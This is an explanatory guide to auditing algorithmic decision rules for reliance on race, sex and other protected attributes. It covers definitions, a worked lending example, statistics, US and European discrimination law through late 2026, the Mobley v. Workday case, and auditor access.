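# Auditing algorithmic decisions for reliance on race, sex and other protected attributes

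## What it means for a decision rule to rely on race or sex

A decision rule is any fixed procedure that turns information about a person into a score, a price or a decision. Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies all use decision rules. A rule can be a short formula, a statistical model fitted to past loans, or a language model that grades résumés. In many of these settings the law forbids basing decisions on certain characteristics, including race and sex, which lawyers call protected attributes. An audit for reliance investigates whether a rule uses such an attribute, either directly or through other information that indicates it.

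The word "audit" comes from social science. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to field experiments in which real people looked for housing so that researchers could see how landlords and agents treated them, and later to studies that sent employers fictitious résumés. People now apply the word to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including studies that only record outcomes. Reliance audits are narrower, since they try to establish whether an algorithm uses forbidden factors or whether its decisions change when those factors change.

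A rule can come to depend on sex or race without anyone intending it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a British medical school that built a computer program in the 1980s to help sort its applications. The school supplied admission files from earlier years as examples, and the program reproduced the earlier decisions, including their bias against women and people with an immigrant background. If the school had noticed only that the program admitted fewer women, it could not have known whether the program used sex itself or some other entry in the file that differed between men and women, or whether the women's files were weaker on grounds that a medical school may properly consider.

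### Three questions about one rule

Let f be the decision rule, A the protected attribute and X all the other inputs. The output for a person is f(X, A), or f(X) if the rule has no access to the attribute. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) treat a pricing algorithm as a fixed function of this kind, which always returns the same price for the same profile.

A decision rule f relies directly on a protected attribute A if changing only A can change the decision, meaning that f(x, 1) differs from f(x, 2) for some value x of the other inputs. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that nobody can meaningfully ask a human decision-maker whether changing A would have changed the decision. A manager asked whether she would have hired the same candidate if the candidate had been a man may lie or may not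 know. An auditor with access to f can run the case again with A changed. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it covers a model that relies on gender purely for accuracy. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a bank wants to predict its customers' incomes but has recorded only their gender, so the most accurate model predicts the male average for men and the female average for women.

**Proxy reliance** is the use of other variables because they stand in for the attribute. It is the hardest of the three kinds of reliance to define. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares two sentences: "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first is about zip code's capacity to indicate race, which depends on where people live and would exist even if there were no lenders. The second is about how a model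 uses zip code. Capacity alone is weak evidence of proxy reliance, because so many variables correlate with race or sex to some degree that an auditor could, as Tschantz warns, go fishing for proxies and find them everywhere.

A rule can use an input that has the capacity to stand in for a protected attribute A without relying on it as a proxy. For example, a count of missed payments may run higher in one group than another and affect the credit score, but a lender can have good reason to use it if it predicts default equally well within each group. Proxy reliance also requires that the rule give the input weight, wholly or partly, because the input stands in for A. Tschantz calls this capacity-induced use. For a simple rule, let b be the weight the rule gives an input, and let b* be the weight the input would have earned on its own, with A taken into account. The difference b − b* is the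 part of the weight that comes from standing in for A.

*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) starts from a stricter definition, under which a proxy must predict the protected attribute perfectly and also have a causal effect on the output. Few single inputs would meet that standard. A definition that allows for degrees of each covers more inputs, but someone has to decide where to set the thresholds.

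The **disparity** is the difference in outcomes between groups, for instance the approval rate of group 1 minus that of group 2, or P(approve | A = 1) − P(approve | A = 2). It is usually the easiest quantity to measure and the one that newspapers report. It is also the one least closely related to reliance, because groups can differ on average in things that bear on the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of college applicants from schools with fewer resources, whose applications may be weaker on average whatever rule the college uses.

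US law has two categories that roughly match these distinctions. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. It covers open exclusions ("no women may apply") and neutral-looking requirements adopted to disfavor a group. An accurate statistic about the group is not a defense. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others without adequate justification. The plaintiff does not have to prove a motive. For example, an employer whose written test screens out more women than men must show a strong connection between the test and the job.

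Direct reliance is relevant to disparate treatment, and disparity is relevant to disparate impact. Lawyers disagree about which of the two covers reliance on a proxy. The nearest British counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination, and *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) notes that direct discrimination in the UK does not depend on intention. In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from its regulation for lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

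### A fictitious lender and three rules

In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. District N is home to 20% of applicants in group 1 and 70% in group 2. Every applicant has a base default risk of 4%. Living in district N adds 2 percentage points in both groups. Belonging to group 2 adds 6 points, from causes that are more common in that group and that the lender does not record. The lender declines anyone whose predicted risk is above 10.5%.

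The lender could predict that risk in three ways:

| | Applicants | True risk | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, outside N | 800 | 4% | 4% | 5.64% | 7% |
| Group 1, in N | 200 | 6% | 6% | 10.67% | 9% |
| Group 2, outside N | 300 | 10% | 10% | 5.64% | 7% |
| Group 2, in N | 700 | 12% | 12% | 10.67% | 9% |
| Group 1 approval rate | | | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Group 2 approval rate | | | 30% | 30% | 100% |

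Rule 1 uses group and district. Its predictions are exactly right, and the lender declines only the 700 group 2 applicants in district N. The rule relies directly on group, because changing only the group label of a group 1 applicant in district N raises the predicted risk from 6% to 12% and turns an approval into a refusal. Outside district N, the same change raises the predicted risk from 4% to 10%, which is still under the cutoff. An auditor who checked only approvals there would miss the reliance on group, though the applicant would pay more if the lender also set interest rates by predicted risk.

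Under Rule 2, the lender has deleted the group column and predicts risk from district alone. Of the 900 applicants in district N, 700 belong to group 2, and the average risk across all 900 is (200 × 6 + 700 × 12) / 900 = 10.67%. Among the 1,100 applicants elsewhere, it is 5.64%. Everyone in district N is now over the cutoff, so the lender rejects them all and approves only the applicants elsewhere, who make up 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2.

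The rule no longer relies directly on group, because there is no label left to change. But deleting the attribute has helped nobody in group 2, where the lender still turns away the same 700 people. The gap in approval rates has narrowed from 70 points to 50 only because the lender now also rejects 200 applicants from group 1 with a true risk of 6%, while it approves 300 people with a true risk of 10%. The deletion has also made the lender's use of group harder to see.

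Computer scientists call the deletion strategy "fairness through unawareness" and have little faith in it. The usual reason, given in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), is that other features, alone or in combination, also encode the attribute. Some in the industry agree. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper with ties to the lender Upstart, says that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information, and concedes that one can argue that a model trained on them presents disparate treatment.

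Rule 2 predicts an average risk of 6.6% for group 1, whose true average is 4.4%, and 9.2% for group 2, whose true average is 11.4%. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, warns that lending models without access to race and gender may be miscalibrated in the same way, meaning that their predicted risks do not match each group's actual default rate. A model that used race and gender was well calibrated for every group in the study's data, but US fair lending law would not permit a lender to use it.

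Rule 3 also has no access to group when it makes a prediction. But it adds only the 2 points of risk that are due to district N itself, because whoever fitted the rule separated the district's effect from the effect of group. It predicts a 9% risk in the district and 7% elsewhere, and the lender approves everyone. The rule has neither direct nor proxy reliance on group, and it produces no disparity in approvals. It is also the least accurate of the three rules at predicting each group's average risk, which it overstates by 3 points for group 1 and understates by 3 points for group 2. The lender could expect 158 defaults on 2,000 loans, against 62 on 1,100 under Rule 2. Whether the law requires a lender to bear the cost of the extra defaults is a separate question from whether its present rule relies on group.

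If the lender keeps Rule 3 but lowers its cutoff to 8%, it again declines every applicant from district N, and the approval rates are 80% and 30%, the same as under Rule 2. Comparing approval rates therefore cannot distinguish a lender that gives the district extra weight because of who lives there from one that does not.

### Reading the statistics

The risks in this example are made up, so their true values are known. A real auditor has to estimate risks from records, and nearly every test uses the same few statistical ideas.

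A regression is an equation that combines inputs to give the expected value of an outcome, with weights chosen to fit the data. An input's weight, called its regression coefficient, is the change in the expected outcome when that input rises by one unit and the other inputs in the equation stay the same. In the lender's data, a regression of default on district alone gives district N a coefficient of 5.03 percentage points, which is the gap between Rule 2's two predictions. Adding group to the equation lowers the district coefficient to 2 points and gives group a coefficient of 6 points.

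Confounding accounts for the missing 3.03 points. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a guide for judges and lawyers, describe a confounding variable as one that correlates with the input under study and affects the outcome, so that the confounder's effect appears to come from the input. In the example, the confounders are the unrecorded causes of default, and group is a marker for them. Group 2 makes up 78% of applicants in district N and 27% elsewhere, a difference of about 50.5 points. Multiplying this difference by the 6 points of extra risk gives 3.03 points. Huang and Hooker base their test for proxy discrimination on this kind of shift, comparing a coefficient from a regression without the protected attribute to the same coefficient when the attribute is included.

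Confounding can also produce a disparity where no decision-maker treats the groups differently. Kaye and Stern describe a hypothetical university with two colleges that admits 44% of its male applicants and 33% of its female applicants. Engineering admits half of the men and half of the women who apply, business admits a quarter of each, and most of the women apply to business. The university might still be responsible for the disparity if it steered women toward business. Which variables an auditor should hold constant depends on how the differences arose, and the auditor cannot determine that from the admissions figures alone.

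The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value because the auditor examined a sample rather than everyone. If an auditor of Rule 2 can examine only 100 randomly chosen applicants from each group, the estimated gap in approval rates will be near the true 50 points, with a standard error of about 6. Another sample would give a slightly different estimate, but hardly ever one near zero.

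The classical formula for the standard error of a regression coefficient assumes random noise in the outcome, but a fixed decision rule has none. Any difference between the rule's decisions and the auditor's regression equation comes from a flaw in the equation. Huang and Hooker corrected for this when analyzing quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers and found that standard errors changed by as much as a factor of 2.6, some up and some down.

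A null hypothesis is the claim being tested, typically that there is no difference between the groups. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many analysts call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, which for large samples means an estimate more than about two standard errors from zero. Kaye and Stern advise against relying strictly on this cutoff.

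A failure to reject the null hypothesis also does not show that a rule is fair, and Huang and Hooker criticize much existing practice on this point. Suppose a rule approves 80% of one group and 70% of another. With 50 applicants from each group, the standard error of the difference is nearly 9 points, and the auditor will usually miss the gap. With 5,000 from each, the standard error is below 1 point, and even a 2-point gap will often be statistically significant, though a regulator might think it too small to pursue.

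## Choose the legal question the audit must answer

The legal question has to come before the choice of test, because different legal claims require proof of different things. Two auditors can therefore disagree about whether the same rule passes, even if neither makes a statistical mistake. For example, the fictitious lender's Rule 3 with the lower cutoff gives group no weight but leaves a 50-point gap in approvals. An auditor looking for disparate treatment would find nothing to report, while one looking for disparate impact would have to explain the gap. Which question to ask depends on the country, the sector and, in the United States at the end of 2026, who is likely to sue.

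### Disparate treatment

Most US doctrine comes from employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers from refusing to hire someone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The simplest case is a rule that openly uses one of these attributes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a public employer made women pay nearly 15% more than men into its pension fund because women on average live longer and collect more. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but still held the higher charge unlawful. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect their future children. The Court held that a benevolent motive does not make an explicitly discriminatory rule neutral.

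The law sometimes permits open use of a protected attribute. Title VII lets an employer hire by sex where sex is a genuine qualification for the job, but it has no such exception for race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a lender use age in a statistically sound credit score, as long as the score does not count old age against the applicant. An auditor should check for such exceptions before calling the use of a protected attribute a violation.

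If the rule does not explicitly use a protected attribute, the claimant has to prove causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which concerned employers who had fired people for being gay or transgender, the Supreme Court described its but-for test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The attribute need not be the only cause or the main one. Applying this test to a decision rule amounts to checking whether the rule relies directly on the attribute.

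Under a but-for test, sex is a cause of a decision if changing the person's sex would change the outcome, but the test doesn't specify what else should stay the same. The majority in *Bostock* compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men. The employer would fire only the man, so sex was a but-for cause. The dissenters thought the right comparison was with a lesbian, whom the employer would also fire. An auditor who changes "male" to "female" on a résumé must similarly decide whether to leave the applicant as captain of a men's rugby team or change it to a women's team.

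Since 1991, Title VII has also covered cases where the attribute was only "a motivating factor", although an employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway does not owe damages. Claims of age discrimination at work still require but-for causation, as do race claims under Section 1981, a civil rights statute from 1866. The difference would matter if an employer screened job applicants the way Rule 1 does. Outside district N, group changes the predicted risk but not the approval, so it would have entered into the employer's decision without being its but-for cause.

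Few employers announce a forbidden reason, so for human decisions courts often use a sequence of inferences from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973):

1. The claimant shows that he belongs to a protected group, that he was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with similar qualifications.
2. The employer offers a legitimate reason, which it does not have to prove.
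3. The claimant shows that the reason is a pretext.

Courts often let a plaintiff open a case in other ways, such as by proving that the employer treated similar people outside the group better. Regression is useful for proving this because it compares people who are alike on the factors the employer says it considered. If a lender says it refused group 2 applicants because of their short credit histories, an auditor can check whether it approved group 1 applicants whose histories were just as short.

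Other claims depend on why somebody adopted a neutral rule. Massachusetts gave veterans preference for civil service jobs when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the preference in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Legislators had known it would hurt women's chances, but the Court required proof that they chose it at least partly "because of" that effect, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* is a constitutional case about state government, but lower courts apply much the same standard to private employers.

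One manager at the fictitious lender might see the 50-point gap and keep Rule 2 because district predicts default. Another might pick district to keep group 2 out. Only the second manager would have acted "because of" the effect, yet both would leave identical approval records. To tell the two motives apart, an auditor would need e-mails, minutes or a list of the variables the lender tried and dropped.

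### Whether a rule can have intent

When a formula makes a decision, a court that needs to find intent has to look for it in the people who built, bought or used the formula. Suppose a developer fits a hiring model to data with a sex column, and keeps the column because the model predicts better with it. An employer who knowingly uses the model treats applicants differently by sex, and after *Manhart* and *Johnson Controls* it hardly matters that nobody involved is hostile to women.

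Liability is less clear if nobody noticed the sex column. The argument for liability is that the rule classifies people by sex on its face, and that sex is a but-for cause of some of its decisions. The argument against is that disparate treatment means intentional discrimination, and nobody chose to treat people differently because of their sex.

Knowledge can also be split between companies. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) explains why a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent. It gives the example of a software vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers using it do not. The employers would lack the knowledge that a claim of intentional discrimination needs, so apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination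 unless the law covers the vendor.

If an auditor reports that a model uses sex and the company keeps using the model, the company can no longer claim it didn't know. A report that the model rejects more women is weaker evidence of intent, because under *Feeney* knowing about an unequal effect does not amount to intending it. The audit report should state these two findings separately.

### Disparate impact

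The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to doing the work well. The Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

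Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case that gets as far as trial now goes through three steps:

1. The claimant proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with a smaller disparity.

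Title VII generally requires a claimant to identify the particular employment practice that caused a disparity. This is hard with software, because a model may combine hundreds of inputs and a rejected applicant seldom knows which of them produced the gap. The statute lets a claimant treat the whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. An auditor with full access to a model can often separate them, at least roughly. A good audit may therefore make that exception unavailable, while giving the claimant the evidence needed to identify a particular practice.

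Only some laws allow disparate impact claims. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and Section 1981 cover only purposeful discrimination. Under the federal law on age discrimination at work, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims.

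### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favorably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. Other directives apply similar definitions to sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation in various fields. Britain's Equality Act 2010 uses much the same definitions and requires the defendant to show that a neutral practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

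Neither kind of claim requires an intention to discriminate. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr. and Mrs. James were both 61, but only he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, because he would have got in free but for his sex. The council's wish to help pensioners made no difference. On this reasoning, if an algorithm used a sex column that nobody had noticed, a British court would find discrimination more readily than an American one.

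A defendant can try to justify indirect discrimination, but generally cannot justify direct discrimination unless it concerns age or falls under a specific statutory exception. Insurers in the EU once had such an exception, which let them price by sex if statistics supported the difference. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in *Test-Achats* (2011), with effect from December 2012. Under that approach, if the lender were an insurer and group meant sex, it could not justify Rule 1 by showing that the rule was accurate. The company could try to justify Rule 2, but besides showing that district predicts losses, it would have to show that no less harmful means would do.

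Claimants in Britain initially have to prove less than claimants in the US. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants had lower pass rates on a promotion test, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain why. A well-measured disadvantage can therefore be enough to make a British employer justify its test, even if the audit has not identified the cause.

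### What federal agencies have changed since April 2025

Under President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025, federal agencies must give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, whichever statute or regulation those rules come from. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the agencies have turned to their own regulations and enforcement policies.

In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. The department maintains that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. The change would affect, for example, a police department that uses a risk score and receives Justice Department grants. Private claimants cannot take the agency's place, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that they have no right to enforce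 disparate-impact regulations under Title VI.

On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a change to Regulation B, its rules for lenders. The change removed an "effects test" modeled on *Griggs* that had been in place since 1977. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, shows the old and new wording side by side. The new commentary still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic.

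The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, followed in August 2026. Under its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the agency will no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context. It will keep bringing disparate-treatment claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it maintains that these claims can show that a supposedly neutral policy hides intentional discrimination. According to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, the FTC has also dropped compliance obligations for three companies that settled with it under the Biden administration.

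### The argument that disparate impact only detects intent

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) goes furthest. The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, wrote the June 9 opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office starts from the premise that the Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race or pressing others to do so. It argues that because nearly every hiring requirement falls harder on some group, an employer who is liable for effects alone will protect itself by making decisions by race to adjust its numbers.

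To keep Title VII constitutional, the office reads disparate impact as an "evidentiary tool", a phrase from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). On this reading a disparity creates liability only when the circumstances make it likely that someone intended it. The office attaches three requirements:

- **Justification.** The employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job.
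- **Causation.** The claimant must show that the particular practice caused the disparity, as opposed to outside conditions or the employer's other practices.
- **Alternative.** The claimant must prove that another practice would serve the employer equally well, cost included, with a smaller disparity. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

If the same reasoning applied to credit, the fictitious lender could keep Rule 2. District predicts default, so the lender has a rational reason to use it. Rule 3 at the original cutoff would remove the gap in approvals, but the lender could reject it as less effective because a larger share of loans would default.

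The main difficulty for the office is the text of the 1991 amendments. Congress required the employer to prove business necessity, and a presumption that tests are job-related shifts much of that burden back to the claimant. The statute also lets the claimant win either because the employer fails to prove business necessity or because it refuses a suitable alternative. The office requires proof of an alternative in every claim, relying on a sentence from *Inclusive Communities*, a housing case.

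The office takes its standard for alternatives partly from *Wards Cove v. Atonio*. Congress passed the 1991 Act partly to overturn that decision, and the Act requires courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided the case. The office can answer that a plurality of the Court had used similar language a year before *Wards Cove*.

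*Griggs* is also a difficult case for the Office of Legal Counsel, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intent. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it imposed a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point, but the Supreme Court did not rest its decision on it. The Court wrote that Congress had directed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

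The constitutional half of the argument is stronger. In *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court warned of serious constitutional questions if liability rested on a statistical disparity alone. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) it interpreted a Voting Rights Act provision on discriminatory results to impose liability only where there is a strong inference of intentional discrimination. But *Inclusive Communities* still allowed impact claims, relying on safeguards to limit them. An employer can also respond to a disparity without sorting anyone by race, for instance by replacing a test that doesn't predict performance with one that does. The present Supreme Court might accept the office's position even if the office has misread the statute.

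Even on the office's reading, an employer can take a legal risk by ignoring an audit. The office treats an employer's refusal of an equally effective alternative as grounds for inferring that its stated reason is a pretext. An employer that keeps its old rule after its own auditor finds such an alternative has supplied evidence of pretext. The office also accepts that statistics can help prove a pattern of intentional discrimination. It expressly does not address age claims.

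### Courts, private claimants and states

None of these agency positions binds a court or a private claimant. The FTC acknowledges in a footnote that its statement does not bind the agency or displace state law. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. A rejected job applicant can still bring an impact claim under Title VII after filing a charge with the EEOC. A mortgage applicant can bring one under the Fair Housing Act, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims.

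The law is less certain for other kinds of credit. NCLC argues that Congress modeled the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on *Griggs*, and cites a Senate report that refers to the case. But the act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes and lacks the phrases about adverse effects found in Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB for that reason. The act also protects creditors who comply in good faith with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

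Two lawsuits challenge the new Regulation B, which remains in force for now. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began the first, in Washington, D.C. The other plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that test lending models for discrimination. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

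State law can impose duties that federal agencies have stopped enforcing:

- **Illinois.** Since January 1, 2026, state law has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever the intent. It also names ZIP codes as a forbidden proxy.
- **California.** Regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law, including disparate impact, to automated decision systems. They make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence.
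- **New Jersey.** In December 2025 the state's civil rights agency adopted rules that spell out disparate-impact liability in employment, housing, credit and other fields.
- **Colorado.** The legislature replaced its 2024 AI act before the main duties took effect, with a law that the governor signed on May 14, 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, describes the new law as requiring "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That was the standard in the old act, so an auditor should check the new text before relying on the description.

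In Connecticut, by contrast, employers have been unable since October 1, 2026 to defend themselves by pointing out that an automated tool drove the decision, according to Mills. The state's human rights commission may take testing for bias into account, but testing does not guarantee protection. A company that operates nationally will usually do business in at least one state where effects still matter legally, so it has a practical reason to measure disparity even where the federal question is intent.

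### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched American case about hiring software shows how differently the two doctrines treat the same facts. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants, and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

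In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. She accepted that the software could plausibly have inferred his race from his degree at a historically Black college and his age from his graduation year. But Mobley had alleged only that Workday was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, which does not amount to intent. He may ask to restore the claims if evidence of intent emerges.

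The impact claims survived. Mobley had to identify a specific practice, a disparity and a causal link, but at that stage he needed only to allege facts that made each one plausible. The judge found enough in the number and timing of the rejections, the range of employers, and allegations that Workday had trained its software on biased data. She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent, because its customers had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting candidates. The EEOC had backed Mobley at this stage, citing its own guidance on AI and adverse impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that this guidance was later deleted.

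In May 2025 the judge preliminarily approved a collective action over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. On June 22, 2026 she allowed claims under California law to go ahead, even for applicants who live and applied elsewhere. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only qualifications.

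The latest reported ruling came in July, when the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that job applicants can bring impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot bring such claims. About a month earlier, another ruling let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege. A company's lawyers may therefore want to commission an audit themselves, which can keep the results from a claimant.

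No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates, and the claimants now need much better evidence than they did in 2024. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed class certification and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments. Workday contends that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. The claimants' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Such reports are weak evidence either way, since they come from people who joined a lawsuit over being rejected. Complete application records from both sets of employers would be a much better test. The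 hearing is on March 9, 2027.

### Which test is evidence of what

An auditor can use the table below to work back from the legal element in dispute to the test that addresses it.

| Test | Legal element on which it is evidence | What the claimant may still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute-change test | Disparate treatment: explicit classification and but-for cause. Direct discrimination | That no exception permits the use and, in the US, that someone knew of it |
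| Paired test | Disparate treatment: but-for cause, where the rule can infer the attribute from a name or other signal. Direct discrimination | That the rule responded to the attribute and not to something else the signal suggests |
| Regression on past decisions | Disparate treatment: worse treatment of similar people, pretext, or a pattern of discrimination | That no legitimate factor missing from the data explains the gap |
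| Comparison of later outcomes, such as defaults | Disparate treatment: a stricter standard for one group | That the standard differed because of the attribute |
| Proxy test | Disparate treatment: a neutral input that stands in for the attribute. Disparate impact: the input that causes the disparity | For treatment, why someone chose or kept the input |
| Comparison of selection rates | Disparate impact: size of the disparity. Indirect discrimination: particular disadvantage | In the US, that a particular practice caused it |
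| Check that the rule predicts performance or default | Disparate impact: business necessity. Indirect discrimination: justification | That a less discriminatory alternative exists, if the defense succeeds |
| Search for a less discriminatory alternative | Disparate impact: the third step. Indirect discrimination: whether the practice is necessary | In the US, that the defendant refused to adopt it |

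## Obtain access, decision records and group labels

The legal question determines which tests an auditor should run, but running them depends on having access to the rule, records of its past decisions, and data on which group each person belongs to. Companies often keep their rules secret, and many have never asked their customers about race.

### What each level of access permits

| Access | Tests it permits | What it cannot show on its own |
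|---|---|---|
| Records of past cases | Comparison of selection rates, regression on past decisions, comparison of later outcomes | What the rule would have decided if one input had been different |
| Queries | Attribute-change test, paired test | Why an input has the weight it has |
| The trained model | The same tests as queries, plus a direct look at weights and internal steps | Who chose the inputs, and for what reason |
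| Training data and design documents | Proxy test that refits the model with the group label included, search for alternatives, evidence of intent | How the rule now in use behaves |

Suppose an auditor has the fictitious lender's files under Rule 2, which list each applicant's district, group and decision. The auditor can measure the 50-point gap in approvals and see that the lender approved nobody from district N. If the auditor can also submit queries and read the predicted risks, they can find that changing an applicant's district to N raises the prediction from 5.64% to 10.67%. But the auditor can't learn from queries that 3.03 points of this increase come from the district acting as a proxy for group. That requires the default records the lender used to fit the rule, with a group label for each borrower.

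Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least query access. With query access, also called black-box access, an auditor can submit any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and see only the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). Their main reason is that the other materials don't determine how the rule behaves. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the developer's other choices. The fictitious lender, for example, could have fitted all three of its rules to the same file of past loans.

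With query access, the auditor can test a rule before anyone uses it, and the company doesn't have to disclose its code or its customers' data. The auditor can also reuse the queries after the developer replaces the model, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same format.

An auditor should ask for scores as well as decisions, because direct reliance can be undetectable from approvals alone, as it is under Rule 1 outside district N.

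Cen and Alur write that query results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is true only if the auditor is querying the version in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and reduced emissions during it, and a company could likewise give an auditor a less discriminatory model than the one it uses for customers. One check is to resubmit a sample of past applications and compare the results with the decisions on file.

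Queries also can't establish what the developers intended. An earlier version of Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* cites an argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor limited to queries has trouble understanding the system as a whole, can't study its components separately, and can't say how to repair it. Cen and Alur agree that auditors often need more access. Whether black-box access is enough matters most for large models, where the auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

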